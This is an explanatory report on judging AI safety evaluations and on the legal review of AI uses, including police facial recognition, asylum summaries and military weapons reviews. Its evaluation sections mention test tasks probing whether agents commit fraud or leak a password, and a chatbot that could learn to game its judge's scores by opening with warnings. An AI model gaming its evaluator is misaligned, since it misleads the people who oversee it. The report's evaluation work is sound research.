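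The other exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. In one task, an agent had to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that one AI judge disagreed with people about 23 per cent of the time on average, and the other about 28 per cent. Across languages, the rates ranged from 15 to 36 per cent for the first judge and from 23 to 41 per cent for the second, and they were generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

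The AI judges were more lenient than people in most languages, although both were stricter in Mandarin. Some verdicts were plainly wrong. For example, one judge noted that an agent had begun a harmful task, then recorded an "outright refusal". Other verdicts were arguable. When an agent started a malicious task and paused to ask a question, people failed it for going along with the request, while some judges passed it because it had not finished the task. A clearer rule would have prevented much of that disagreement.

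UK AISI concludes that AI judges cannot yet reliably replace people in assessing agents. The judges were 2025 models, and current models would probably catch more of the false refusals. Even a perfect judge would sometimes have disagreed with these annotators, because a single person graded all the Farsi replies in the multilingual exercise and one Korean reviewer reached a different verdict on rereading the same reply. The agent figures also leave out tasks that annotators marked "not applicable", which were often the hardest to assess.

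The agent exercise weakens the idea that English is always safer. The agents passed about 40 per cent of the tasks in English, slightly more than in other languages overall, but only one of the two did better in English.

### Annotators who can see the judge's verdict

People who see a verdict before forming their own opinion tend to lean towards it. Agreeing takes less effort, and a fluent defence of a questionable reply makes the reply look better.

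In the multilingual exercise, Japan's annotators could see the judge's verdicts. On one set of prompts they graded 800 replies, 400 from each model. They agreed with all 52 of the judge's failures but overturned 59 of its passes. The judge may have failed only replies that were obviously bad, or the annotators may have read the passes carefully and accepted the failures without checking them carefully. The results can't show which, and the Japanese team recommends hiding the verdicts in future.

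The organisers of the agent exercise took up this criticism. Seah and colleagues kept the verdicts off the main annotation sheet, but annotators could still refer to them. This is better than printing them beside each task, but annotators would be most tempted to consult them in difficult cases, where an independent opinion is most valuable. If many did so, the real disagreement was higher than 23 and 28 per cent. However, annotators who know they are checking a machine might also look for its mistakes, which would inflate the figures. An organiser could measure the effect by showing the verdicts to a random half of the annotators.

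### Writing experts' reasoning into a judge

The judges in these exercises worked from fairly general instructions. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that a judge can do much better if it has the experts' own standards to apply. Their method has five steps:

1. Senior experts grade real AI outputs and explain their reasoning. Interviewers ask what they noticed and what would have changed their verdict.
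2. A small team turns the reasoning they share into written standards.
3. Other experts apply the standards independently. A senior expert settles their disagreements, and the team rewrites any standard that keeps causing them. If experts disagree on principle, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary.
4. Engineers build the judge and adjust it until it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving. They may no longer change the standards.
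5. The team tests the judge on examples it has held back.

Without the ban on changing the standards in step 4, engineers could gradually redefine "neutral" as whatever the judge can easily detect.

Goldfarb and colleagues tried the method on AI models' answers about the news. The table gives the agreement between two experts as Krippendorff's alpha and the judge's score as F1, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the experts' labels that it found. Both measures have a maximum of 1, but the two columns aren't comparable because only alpha corrects for chance.

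| What they graded | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge against experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Political neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of any political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

They also had two AI coding agents write their own rubrics for source quality from a short description of the task. The expert-guided judge agreed with the experts on which sources were problematic with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for judges using the agents' rubrics. Some of this gap was inevitable because the agents had not been told what the experts had decided, such as that any state-controlled outlet was a problem. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary model given the finished standards. Goldfarb and colleagues plan further experiments on how much each kind of expert input contributes. Even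 the expert-guided judge's rankings of whole answers matched the experts' only loosely, with a correlation of 0.37.

This is still the best case for automation so far, because the experts set their standards first and the AI judge then had to meet them on new examples. But the evidence is limited. Two experts labelled about 100 to 160 test items for each standard, all in one field, and another panel might have set different standards. Every new field needs its own experts and standards. The paper argues that companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework", but Forum AI, the organisation behind it, builds such judges.

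The interviews are probably the most valuable part for the district to copy. A Farsi-speaking counsellor could explain what a polite refusal looks like, and the judge's instructions could then include that explanation.

### Qualifying a judge

Before relying on an AI judge, the district should find out which of its questions the judge can answer. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations...*, had three AI judges answer seven yes-or-no questions about 64 replies to messages describing psychosis. The best judge's overall kappa with the human verdicts was 0.75, and a majority vote of all three judges was no better overall. The best judge's kappa was a perfect 1.00 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but the majority vote's kappa was only 0.34 on whether the reply embellished the person's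 delusion.

The district could therefore have an AI judge check whether a reply gives the crisis line's number, and have clinicians check whether it goes along with a harmful belief. The district would still need to run its own test, because the human raters in this study had no clinical training. Clinicians might have answered differently, even on the question where the judge matched the raters perfectly.

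The test should use replies that the judge's developers have not seen, in every language the pupils write in. Experts label the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The district then counts the judge's errors separately for each question and language, and compares them with a limit it set beforehand, such as missing no more than 5 per cent of unsafe replies.

A single summary score is a poor threshold. Goldfarb and colleagues aim for an F1 above 0.70, averaged across categories and weighted by size. If experts pass 82 per cent of replies, a judge that passes everything scores 0.74 on this measure without catching one unsafe reply. A supplier could therefore meet the target with a useless judge, although Goldfarb and colleagues' own judge also did well on small categories.

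The human ratings used in the test also need checking. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 between an AI judge and a human consensus about flattery in chatbots. The paper discloses that the five raters were Keough and people from Keough's immediate circle, and that their agreement with one another was much lower. It also reports that nobody recorded which model produced each score, although the software could switch judges partway through. The district should log the judge's exact version and instructions with every verdict, and repeat the test when either changes.

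### Correcting a judge's score

Even a qualified judge makes mistakes, often in the same direction. In the Japanese part of the multilingual exercise, the judge passed 359 of one model's 400 replies and the annotators passed 319. Relying on the judge alone would have put the pass rate at about 90 per cent instead of 80. Experts can correct this kind of error by checking a random sample.

Suppose the district collects 10,000 of the chatbot's replies and the judge passes 90 per cent of them as safe. Experts read a random sample of 400 without seeing the judge's verdicts.

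| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 320 | 40 | 360 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 328 | 72 | 400 |

The judge passed 40 replies that the experts failed, and failed 8 that they passed. On balance it was too generous by 32 replies in 400, or 8 percentage points, so the district subtracts 8 points from its score:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all replies − (passed only by judge − passed only by experts) ÷ sample size

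= 90% − (40 − 8) ÷ 400 = 82%

A different 400 replies would have given a slightly different answer. To estimate by how much, count each reply as +1 if only the judge passed it, −1 if only the experts did, and 0 if they agreed. The average of these numbers is 0.08, and their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

variance = 48 ÷ 400 − 0.08² = 0.1136

standard error = √(0.1136 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.017

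Two standard errors are about 3.4 points. If the experts had read all 10,000 replies, they would probably have passed between 78.6 and 85.4 per cent.

The judge contributed little to this result. The experts passed 328 of their 400 replies, also 82 per cent, and that estimate alone has a margin of about 3.8 points. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts narrowed the margin only to 3.4 points, about as much as 120 more expert ratings would have done. With a more accurate judge, one that wrongly passed 10 replies in the sample and wrongly failed 2, the margin would be 1.7 points, and the district would need about 1,400 expert ratings to match that without a judge.

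### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the experts' sample is random. Keough's raters read 73 replies, mostly ones on which the judge's repeated votes had differed widely. Reading such replies is a sensible way to look for problems, but it can't show how far off the judge is on average. The same is true of reading replies that pupils complained about.

It also assumes that the experts judged independently. If they had seen the judge's verdicts and accepted them on half of the 40 replies that only the judge passed, the corrected rate would be 87 per cent instead of 82, and the margin of error would shrink to about 2.6 points. The district would then be more confident in a less accurate estimate.

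A correction goes out of date when the chatbot, the judge or the pupils' messages change, and the district then needs a new sample. Replies written in September, for example, may not represent those written in the exam season. The problem is worse if the supplier uses the judge's scores to improve the chatbot, because the chatbot may learn habits that raise its scores without making its replies better, such as opening with a warning.

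If the experts disagree on principle, the result depends on who reads the sample. The district's panel never agreed on 18 of its first 300 replies (6 per cent) because of the dispute about promising to keep a secret. That share is larger than the 3.4-point margin. Until the board settles the question, the district should report two rates, one for each answer.

An average also reveals little about rare but serious failures. If one reply in a thousand encourages self-harm, about ten of the 10,000 do, but a random sample of 400 has a 67 per cent chance of containing none. Experts should therefore also read every reply that the judge fails for encouraging self-harm, and write messages designed to provoke such replies. They should keep these results out of the correction, because neither set of replies is a random sample.

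Problems in small groups can go unnoticed in the same way. If 300 of the 10,000 replies are in Farsi, a random sample of 400 will contain about 12. If experts failed half of the Farsi replies, the overall rate would hardly change. Twelve replies are also too few to give a useful rate for Farsi alone, because the margin of error would be about 29 percentage points either way. The district should have a Farsi-speaking clinician read all 300.

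## Deciding whether a use is lawful

The district's chatbot could satisfy every clinician on the panel, in English and in Farsi, and still be unlawful. If the district has no legal power to store what pupils write at night, storing it is unlawful however good the chatbot's replies are. Lawyers decide such questions, but they depend on testers for many of the facts, and testers who don't know what the lawyers have to decide may measure the wrong thing.

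### The steps of a legal review

A lawyer can work through the questions below in order for civilian uses, but weapons come under a separate body of law. If a civilian use fails an early step, the organisation usually has to redesign it before the later steps are worth doing.

| Step | What the lawyer decides | What testers can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable law | Which countries' laws, and which fields of law, cover the use | Where the data comes from and goes, and what the system infers about people |
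| Legal basis | What permits the use, and whether the rules limit officials' discretion | Which settings staff can change, and what happens when they do |
| Necessity and proportionality | Whether the aim justifies the intrusion | Benefits, errors and numbers affected, compared with a milder alternative |
| Equality | Whether the use puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage | Outcomes and error rates for each group |
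| Procedural fairness | Whether people can learn of a decision, answer it and challenge it | Whether someone can trace an output to its source and correct it |

The first step, deciding whether a law applies, can take years. Clearview AI, an American company that built a search engine for faces from photographs on the internet, lost a British tribunal case in 2025 over whether European data protection law applies to it. Its appeal was due for hearing in October 2026 (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope of GDPR*).

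Whether a use is lawful depends as much on the field of use as on the country. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains that EU directives protect job applicants from discrimination by race, sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but protect customers of shops and services only from discrimination by race and sex. The directives don't cover discrimination by income. A scoring model that disadvantages older people could therefore break EU law in recruitment and fall outside the directives in retail, although national law may go further.

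A legal basis has to be more than a general power. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, any interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law". This means the rules must be public, and clear enough for people to foresee roughly how officials will use them.

For proportionality, British courts ask four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
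2. Does the measure help to achieve it?
3. Could a less intrusive measure do the job about as well?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected?

Testers can answer most of the second question. They can help with the third only if they have also tested the alternative, which for the attendance tool might mean comparing the letters with phone calls from the officer. The first and fourth are matters of judgement, but nobody can answer the fourth sensibly without knowing how many people the tool wrongly accuses.

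Equality law bans discrimination, which concerns what happens to people. British public bodies also have an equality duty under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires them to give proper thought to equality before making a decision. An authority that fails to do this breaks the duty even if its system treats everyone equally.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

South Wales Police's live facial recognition system has been through most of these steps in court. The force used it about 50 times at large public events between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras on vans or poles filmed everyone who passed, and software compared each face with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If the two faces were similar enough, an officer looked at both pictures and decided whether to send colleagues to speak to the person. The software may have scanned 500,000 faces in total, nearly all of people who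 were of no interest to the police.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had been near police facial recognition cameras twice, once in a shopping street and once at a protest outside a defence exhibition. He lost in the lower court, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) calls the result "a narrow victory".

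The first ground was the discretion left to officers. Both sides agreed that the police had the power to use the system, but the force's policies did not properly settle who could go on a watchlist or where officers could put the cameras. One watchlist category was people "simply of possible interest" for intelligence purposes. The judges held that these gaps left too much to individual officers, so the use was not "in accordance with the law". This ground would have applied even if the system had never made a mistake.

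Bridges also won on the data protection impact assessment, which the law required the force to carry out. The force's assessment discussed privacy but overlooked the excessive discretion, so the judges held that the force had neither properly assessed the risks to people's rights nor dealt with them.

He lost on proportionality. Bridges argued that the lower court should have counted the intrusion on everyone the cameras scanned, as well as on him. The judges answered that the effect on each of the others was as slight as the effect on him, and that weighing it against the benefits takes judgement and is not a matter of multiplication. Testers may find this odd, since half a million scans seem to matter more than one. A court might also take a different view of permanent cameras, which scan the same commuters every day. (His other unsuccessful ground concerned a policy document that the law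 had not yet required at the time of the two deployments.)

Technical evidence mattered most in the third successful ground, the equality duty. Bridges argued that facial recognition can make more mistakes with women and with people from ethnic minorities. The lower court had rejected this argument because there was no firm evidence that this software did so. The Court of Appeal accepted the ground without finding that the software was biased, because the duty required the force to try to find out and it had never done so. The judges understood that the supplier had commercial reasons for keeping details of its training data secret, but did not accept this as an excuse for the force. They also held that having an officer check each match was not enough, since people misidentify faces too.

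The force had figures on the people the software had flagged. But to protect privacy, the system immediately deleted everyone else's biometric data, so nobody knew the make-up of the crowd. Suppose that 20 of 100 false alarms concern Black passers-by. If the crowd is 5 per cent Black, the false-alarm rate for Black people is nearly five times the rate for everyone else. If the crowd is 40 per cent Black, it is less than half the rate for everyone else.

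A police force can solve this problem by having volunteers of known age, sex and ethnicity walk past the cameras. The test has to use the same threshold that officers will use, which is the similarity score at which the software reports a match. A lower threshold misses fewer wanted people but causes more false alarms. Most systems let the police change the threshold, and a bias test at one threshold is weak evidence about bias at another.

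### The law on police facial recognition since Bridges

Two people challenged the facial recognition policy that the Metropolitan Police in London adopted in September 2024. The software had matched one of them, Shaun Thompson, to a photograph of his brother, and officers threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. The other, Silkie Carlo, directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The High Court ruled against them in April 2026, holding in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026) that the policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

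The policy allows three uses: at crime or missing-person hotspots, for the security of major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise deployments. Thompson and Carlo objected that police could choose hotspots partly by "operational experience", which seemed to let officers act on hunches. The judges took the phrase to mean the force's collective, evidence-based experience, applied alongside crime data.

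The judges also refused to admit expert reports on the technology's geographical reach and effectiveness, because neither subject could help them decide the only legal question, which was whether the policy was clear enough. A report on effectiveness might have been central if the claimants had brought a proportionality challenge, but they did not, and they did not rely on the equality duty either. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Police forces elsewhere therefore can't treat the ruling as general approval of facial recognition. Big Brother Watch is campaigning in support of an appeal.

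Much of Carlo's own evidence failed for another reason. The judges accepted that she had watched many deployments, but held that she had become an advocate and was mostly giving opinions. Observers who want their evidence to be useful in court should record what they saw, such as the number of people stopped and how long officers held them, separately from their opinions.

The government now plans to legislate. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, the existing requirements are spread across "a vast patchwork system". A new law would require police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and intelligence-led, with independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, a code of practice, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework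 for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies.

The government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament when the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) appeared on 17 November, so none of this was law. The commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan but wanted to know how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether a particular application works and is acceptable. For now, police in England and Wales can use live facial recognition without a dedicated statute, but their policy must limit whom they look for and where. They must also assess the data protection risks, look into possible bias and keep each use proportionate.

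The government's evidence on benefits shows why Webster's questions matter. The Home Office reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months, and that crime there fell by 10.5 per cent against the previous year. The arrests are relevant to whether the cameras help, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence because the announcement doesn't compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras. It also doesn't give the number of faces scanned or people wrongly stopped in Croydon, which anyone weighing the benefits against the harm would need.

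### Why EU discrimination law is hard to automate

Bias tests measure differences between groups, and someone then has to decide whether a difference is unlawful. Many engineers would like a threshold to build into their software, but Weerts and colleagues write that lawyers who are asked for one usually answer with some version of "it depends".

EU law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected characteristic such as sex, and the law allows very few exceptions. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a police force that accepted only applicants at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded most women. An organisation can justify such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means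 to a legitimate aim.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that nobody can turn the law on indirect discrimination into a fixed statistical test. In each case, judges have to decide which group may be at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how serious the disadvantage must be, what evidence counts, and whether the employer's reasons are good enough. Their decisions depend partly on the country's history and politics. Legislators left judges this freedom on purpose, and Wachter and colleagues think they were right to.

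But the same freedom creates two problems when software makes the decisions. A company may choose, from many published measures of fairness, the one that makes its system look best. Victims also may not realise that anything has happened. A woman who reads a job advertisement with a height limit can see the problem, but an applicant rejected by ranking software can't see who else it rejected. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as a common starting point for evidence, though judges would still decide what it means.

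### Conditional demographic disparity in numbers

Suppose a company uses software to select trainees for two programmes. Programme A receives 100 applications from women and 400 from men, while programme B receives 400 from women and 100 from men. The software accepts 60 per cent of applicants of each sex for A and 20 per cent for B.

| | Women accepted | Women rejected | Men accepted | Men rejected |
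|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 60 | 40 | 240 | 160 |
| Programme B | 80 | 320 | 20 | 80 |
| Both | 140 | 360 | 260 | 240 |

Demographic disparity compares a group's share of the rejections with its share of the acceptances:

disparity = women's share of those rejected − women's share of those accepted

= 360 ÷ 600 − 140 ÷ 400 = 60% − 35% = 25 percentage points

The conditional version makes the comparison within each programme. In A, women are 20 per cent of those rejected and 20 per cent of those accepted. In B, they are 80 per cent of both. One way to get a single figure is to average the disparities, weighted by the number of applications:

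conditional disparity = (500 × 0 + 500 × 0) ÷ 1,000 = 0

So the same thousand decisions show either a large disparity or none. Which figure matters depends on why women applied to B. If they preferred the work and B has fewer places, a comparison within programmes seems fair. But if the company advertised A mainly to men, that comparison hides the discrimination. The table would be identical in both cases, so a court could not use it to decide which comparison to make, but the company's advertisements might help.

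A test that uses the wrong condition can miss indirect discrimination. The height rule treats women and men of the same height alike, so a tester who compared only people of equal height would find no disparity. That tester would have conditioned on the cause of the disadvantage, and the EU's Court of Justice treated such a rule as indirect discrimination.

The size of the disparity is also a poor guide to how much worse one group fares. If 100 women and 100 men apply and an employer accepts 90 women and all the men, women are 100 per cent of those rejected and 47 per cent of those accepted, a disparity of 53 points. If it accepts 45 women and 50 men instead, the disparity is only 5 points, although women's chance of acceptance is nine tenths of men's in both cases. The average disparity across programmes can also be zero because a disadvantage to women in one programme offsets a disadvantage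 to men in another. And if testers condition on programme, age, region and qualifications together, they may have only three or four people left in each comparison.

Testers can deal with most of this by giving the lawyers the whole table, including acceptance rates for all applicants together and within each programme. The conditional figure is useful as a warning to look more closely. A low figure doesn't prove that the company acted lawfully, and a claimant doesn't necessarily need statistics to start a case, as Weerts and colleagues note.

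A current language model can read the case law and argue about which comparison a court would choose, but the choice is still the court's to make, as it is with any rule that has what Hart called an open texture.

### AI summaries in asylum claims

In Bridges, the police had to decide whether to stop someone in the street. An official who refuses an asylum claim may be sending a person back to torture, so the law demands more care over the facts. The Home Office has introduced two AI tools to help these officials. One summarises applicants' interviews, and the other searches the department's information about their countries and writes an answer. An official still decides the claim.

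*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a joint legal opinion of March 2026, reviews both tools. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, commissioned it to help civil society challenge government uses of AI. According to the opinion, the Home Office says the tools "aid efficiency". The lawyers accept efficiency as a good aim, given the backlog of claims, but doubt that the Home Office has done enough to use the tools lawfully.

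Britain has no general statute on AI, but human rights, equality, data protection and ordinary public law all apply. The lawyers expect the government's *AI Playbook*, a guide for departments, to influence how courts apply these laws.

The main public-law problem is that the Home Office seems to know little about how accurate the tools are. British authorities must take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before they decide, which lawyers call the Tameside duty after a 1976 case. In the pilot, 9 per cent of the interview summaries were inaccurate, but the lawyers could not find out what counted as inaccurate or how anyone had measured it. A summary with the wrong date for a bus journey might count the same as one that left out an account of torture. For the search tool, the only published figure is that 5 per cent of users were "not confident" in its accuracy, which does not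 measure how accurate the tool is.

The lawyers also see a risk that officials will rely on a summary and never read the full interview. If the summary left out something important, the decision could be unlawful because the official had not considered all the relevant evidence. The summaries have no references to the interview passages they came from, so they are slow to check. The lawyers add that the Home Office did only limited bias testing, published no equality assessment, and has given no public sign that it considered an alternative without AI.

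Applicants apparently don't know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims, and they never see the summary. The lawyers' firmest conclusion is that not telling applicants is likely to be unlawful on grounds of procedural fairness. Sending them the summary would also be an easy way to catch errors, since an applicant could spot at once that it has the wrong village or leaves out an arrest.

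This advice was written for a campaign group from public information, and a court that heard the Home Office's side might disagree with it. The department may have made assessments that it has not published, in which case some of the criticism would be about secrecy rather than a failure to check. The 9 per cent also needs a comparison with officials working without AI, who will miss things in a long interview too.

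Testers could supply much of the missing information. Asylum specialists could mark the facts that matter in 300 old interviews, and testers could count how many of those facts the summaries keep. They could then give half of a group of officials the summary and the full interview, and the other half only the interview, and compare how many of the marked facts each half considers. This trial would show whether the tool makes officials overlook evidence.

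### Software that derives legal requirements

Reviews like these take many hours of lawyers' time, and AI can already do part of the work. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tested TERE4AI, a tool that stores the EU AI Act as a network of separate duties, permissions and exemptions. The tool reads a system's documentation and proposes facts about the system, which a person can correct. It then applies fixed rules to determine the system's risk level under the Act, and uses a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to write requirements that cite the relevant provisions.

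The researchers ran it on two open-source systems, one that ranks job applicants and one that outlines organs in medical scans and predicts body statistics. It produced 250 requirements. Five experts in AI ethics, none of them chosen for being a lawyer, rated a random sample of 37 requirements on the duties that apply to high-risk systems. A majority rated all 37 correct and complete, 35 clear, and 36 specific to the system.

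These are good results for a first draft, although the experts' ratings barely distinguish better requirements from worse ones. Almost every score was a 4 or a 5, and Krippendorff's alpha was −0.13 for correctness. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with the majority on the correctness and completeness of all 37 requirements. But a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the majority just as often on those two questions, and more often on the other two.

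The experts had more trouble with the first question in a legal review, which is how the Act classifies the system. All five agreed with the tool that the recruitment system was high-risk. The tool also classed the medical system as high-risk. Three experts agreed, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one could not tell. The tool also left 77 of 88 facts about the two systems blank, because it reads only the documentation and keeps a fact only if it can quote the text. It can therefore miss facts that a lawyer needs if the developer left them out of the documentation.

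The tool also decides which articles of the Act apply, but doesn't check whether each duty within them applies. One expert objected that a requirement used "must" for something the Act makes optional. Missing duties could not lower the scores, because the experts rated only what the tool had written. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues say the tool doesn't replace a legal expert, and they plan a further study with lawyers. Until there is better evidence, a lawyer who receives such a list should first check the risk level and look for what is missing.

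## Legal review of military AI

The EU AI Act exempts systems meant only for military use, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, imposes an older duty. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) traces this kind of duty back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Legal review of weapons is therefore one of the oldest formal requirements for experts to judge a technology before anyone uses it.

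### Whom the duty binds

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 were known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 article that Buchan cites. The true number may be higher, because states usually keep their reviews secret. During the negotiations, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Review is therefore left to each state. A state that buys a weapon abroad cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or the selling state's review.

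The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both review weapons as a matter of national policy. American reviews began in 1974, three years before the protocol. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three American processes that draw on the same evidence. Lawyers assess whether forces could use a weapon lawfully. Under a policy called Directive 3000.09, senior officials separately review autonomous weapons, and test teams establish what a system can do.

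There is disagreement about whether states outside the protocol also have a legal duty to conduct reviews. The Geneva Conventions oblige every party "to respect and to ensure respect" for international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. Goussac and Liivoja argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that a state must check its military AI to meet this obligation, including after the AI enters service. Buchan accepts that the obligation requires a review but thinks it covers less than Article 36 does, so that a state has to check a weapon only before fielding it and only against humanitarian law.

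### The steps of a review

Article 36 does not prescribe a method, but the order of work is fairly clear. The reviewer first establishes what the capability is and how forces will normally use it. The review does not cover possible misuse.

This first step also determines whether the state has to review the system. "Means of warfare" includes equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan concludes that software for navigation or mapping terrain needs no review, but software that suggests targets does, even if people make every final decision. Buchan's examples are Lavender and Gospel, which, according to press reports, Israel used in Gaza to identify people and buildings as possible targets. American policy covers only weapons and weapon systems, so an American lawyer would first have to decide whether such software is part of one.

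The description should include the staff and procedures around the software. Much of the debate about AI weapons concerns whether a human approves the attack. *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents an article by Mitt Regan, who considers this focus too narrow because people and software interact at many earlier stages of choosing a target.

The reviewer then checks the rules on weapons. Some treaties ban a whole category, such as chemical weapons. General rules prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate weapons, which forces cannot direct at a specific military target. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats an autonomous weapon as indiscriminate by nature if it is so opaque that its users cannot predict or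 explain what it does.

Some lawyers think reviewers should also apply "the dictates of public conscience", a phrase from the protocol. That would bring much of the question of appropriateness into the legal review. Buchan thinks states have not accepted this in practice, and that the phrase only helps lawyers interpret other rules.

The rules on targeting come next, and they govern each attack:

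- **Distinction** requires forces to direct attacks only at military targets.
- **Proportionality** prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It is a different test from the one civilian courts use.
- **Precautions** require commanders to do everything feasible to reduce harm to civilians.

Commanders usually apply these rules. The reviewer asks whether the new system would make them harder to follow.

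Reviewers need evidence from testing, and most of them depend on engineers to explain it. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a system distinguishes civilians from combatants so well, its success may be "more luck than judgement". This is too pessimistic about large tests, since a system does not get thousands of representative cases right by luck. The lack of an explanation matters more when conditions change, because the reviewer has little idea which changes will cause failures.

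Finally, the reviewer approves the system, rejects it or attaches conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous armed vehicle that reliably tells combatants from civilians at low speed in good weather, but does much worse at high speed in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle's use to the conditions in which it did well. A less predictable system might need direct human control throughout. If no workable condition makes a system's use lawful, the state cannot field it.

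### Circumstances that no test score contains

Buchan uses the example of a soldier firing into dense woodland to show that distinction depends on what the attacker knows at the time. A soldier who fires because something rustled has probably made an indiscriminate attack, but the same shots would probably be lawful if the soldier had intelligence that the enemy was about to attack from that woodland.

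Proportionality depends even more on circumstances. Suppose software correctly predicts that destroying a bridge would kill two civilians. If the enemy is about to cross the bridge to storm a town, a commander might reasonably judge the attack proportionate. Once the enemy has crossed and no longer needs the bridge, the same two deaths would be hard to justify. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the military advantage changes with the plans of both sides that day.

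In its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned, the ICRC holds that "technical indicators can never substitute" for the judgements that the law requires of people, such as whether forces may lawfully target a person or object. Commanders may still use software, which can help them meet their legal obligation to consider all the information available. But a commander who relied on the output of a single tool would probably not meet that obligation.

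Two arguments support this position. The first is that current systems are opaque and fail in unexpected ways, although better systems could partly overcome these problems. The second is Hart's point that someone must take responsibility for deciding a doubtful case. However, a commander may take that responsibility only in name. In *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, Droege told the UN Security Council that the speed and scale of these tools might lead to "simple rubber-stamping".

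### The case for relying on tests

A defender of testing can accept all this and reply that a weapons review assesses a system in normal use rather than deciding on a particular attack. Engineers can measure much of that normal use, including how often the system mistakes an ambulance for a military lorry at different distances and in different weather. Reviewers of older weapons already relied on figures for accuracy and error. The ICRC acknowledges that some armed forces also use software to estimate civilian casualties.

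Shared criteria could also make reviews more consistent. Secrecy lets one state examine a system closely while another barely looks at it, and outsiders cannot tell which state did which. The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, wants benchmarks that the government defines and can apply to any supplier's product, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. Droege notes that promoters once described chemical weapons as more benign than artillery, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets. A state that insists on test results is less likely to believe such claims, which is another reason to measure performance.

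Reviewers can rely largely on tests to determine whether forces can direct a weapon at a military target. They can reject a system on a bad enough test result alone. For example, a system that cannot recognise ambulances is unfit for use on any street that has them. After a good result, a lawyer must still judge whether the measured error rate is acceptable for the proposed use, because humanitarian law sets no maximum.

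Tests are also weakest for systems that make targeting assessments by themselves, although these systems need testing most. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) argues that reviewers must apply the targeting rules to such a system before anyone deploys it. They would then have to test how it judges situations like the one at the bridge, but realistic simulations of war are hard to build.

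### Four difficulties with AI

Goussac and Liivoja identify four reasons why methods for reviewing older weapons do not transfer easily to AI.

Armed forces use AI for intelligence, command and many other functions, so lawyers may have to apply human rights law or the law on self-defence as well as the rules on weapons. Whether a use is lawful depends more on the circumstances than on the system's design. Goussac and Liivoja therefore want reviewers to state the conditions for lawful use instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

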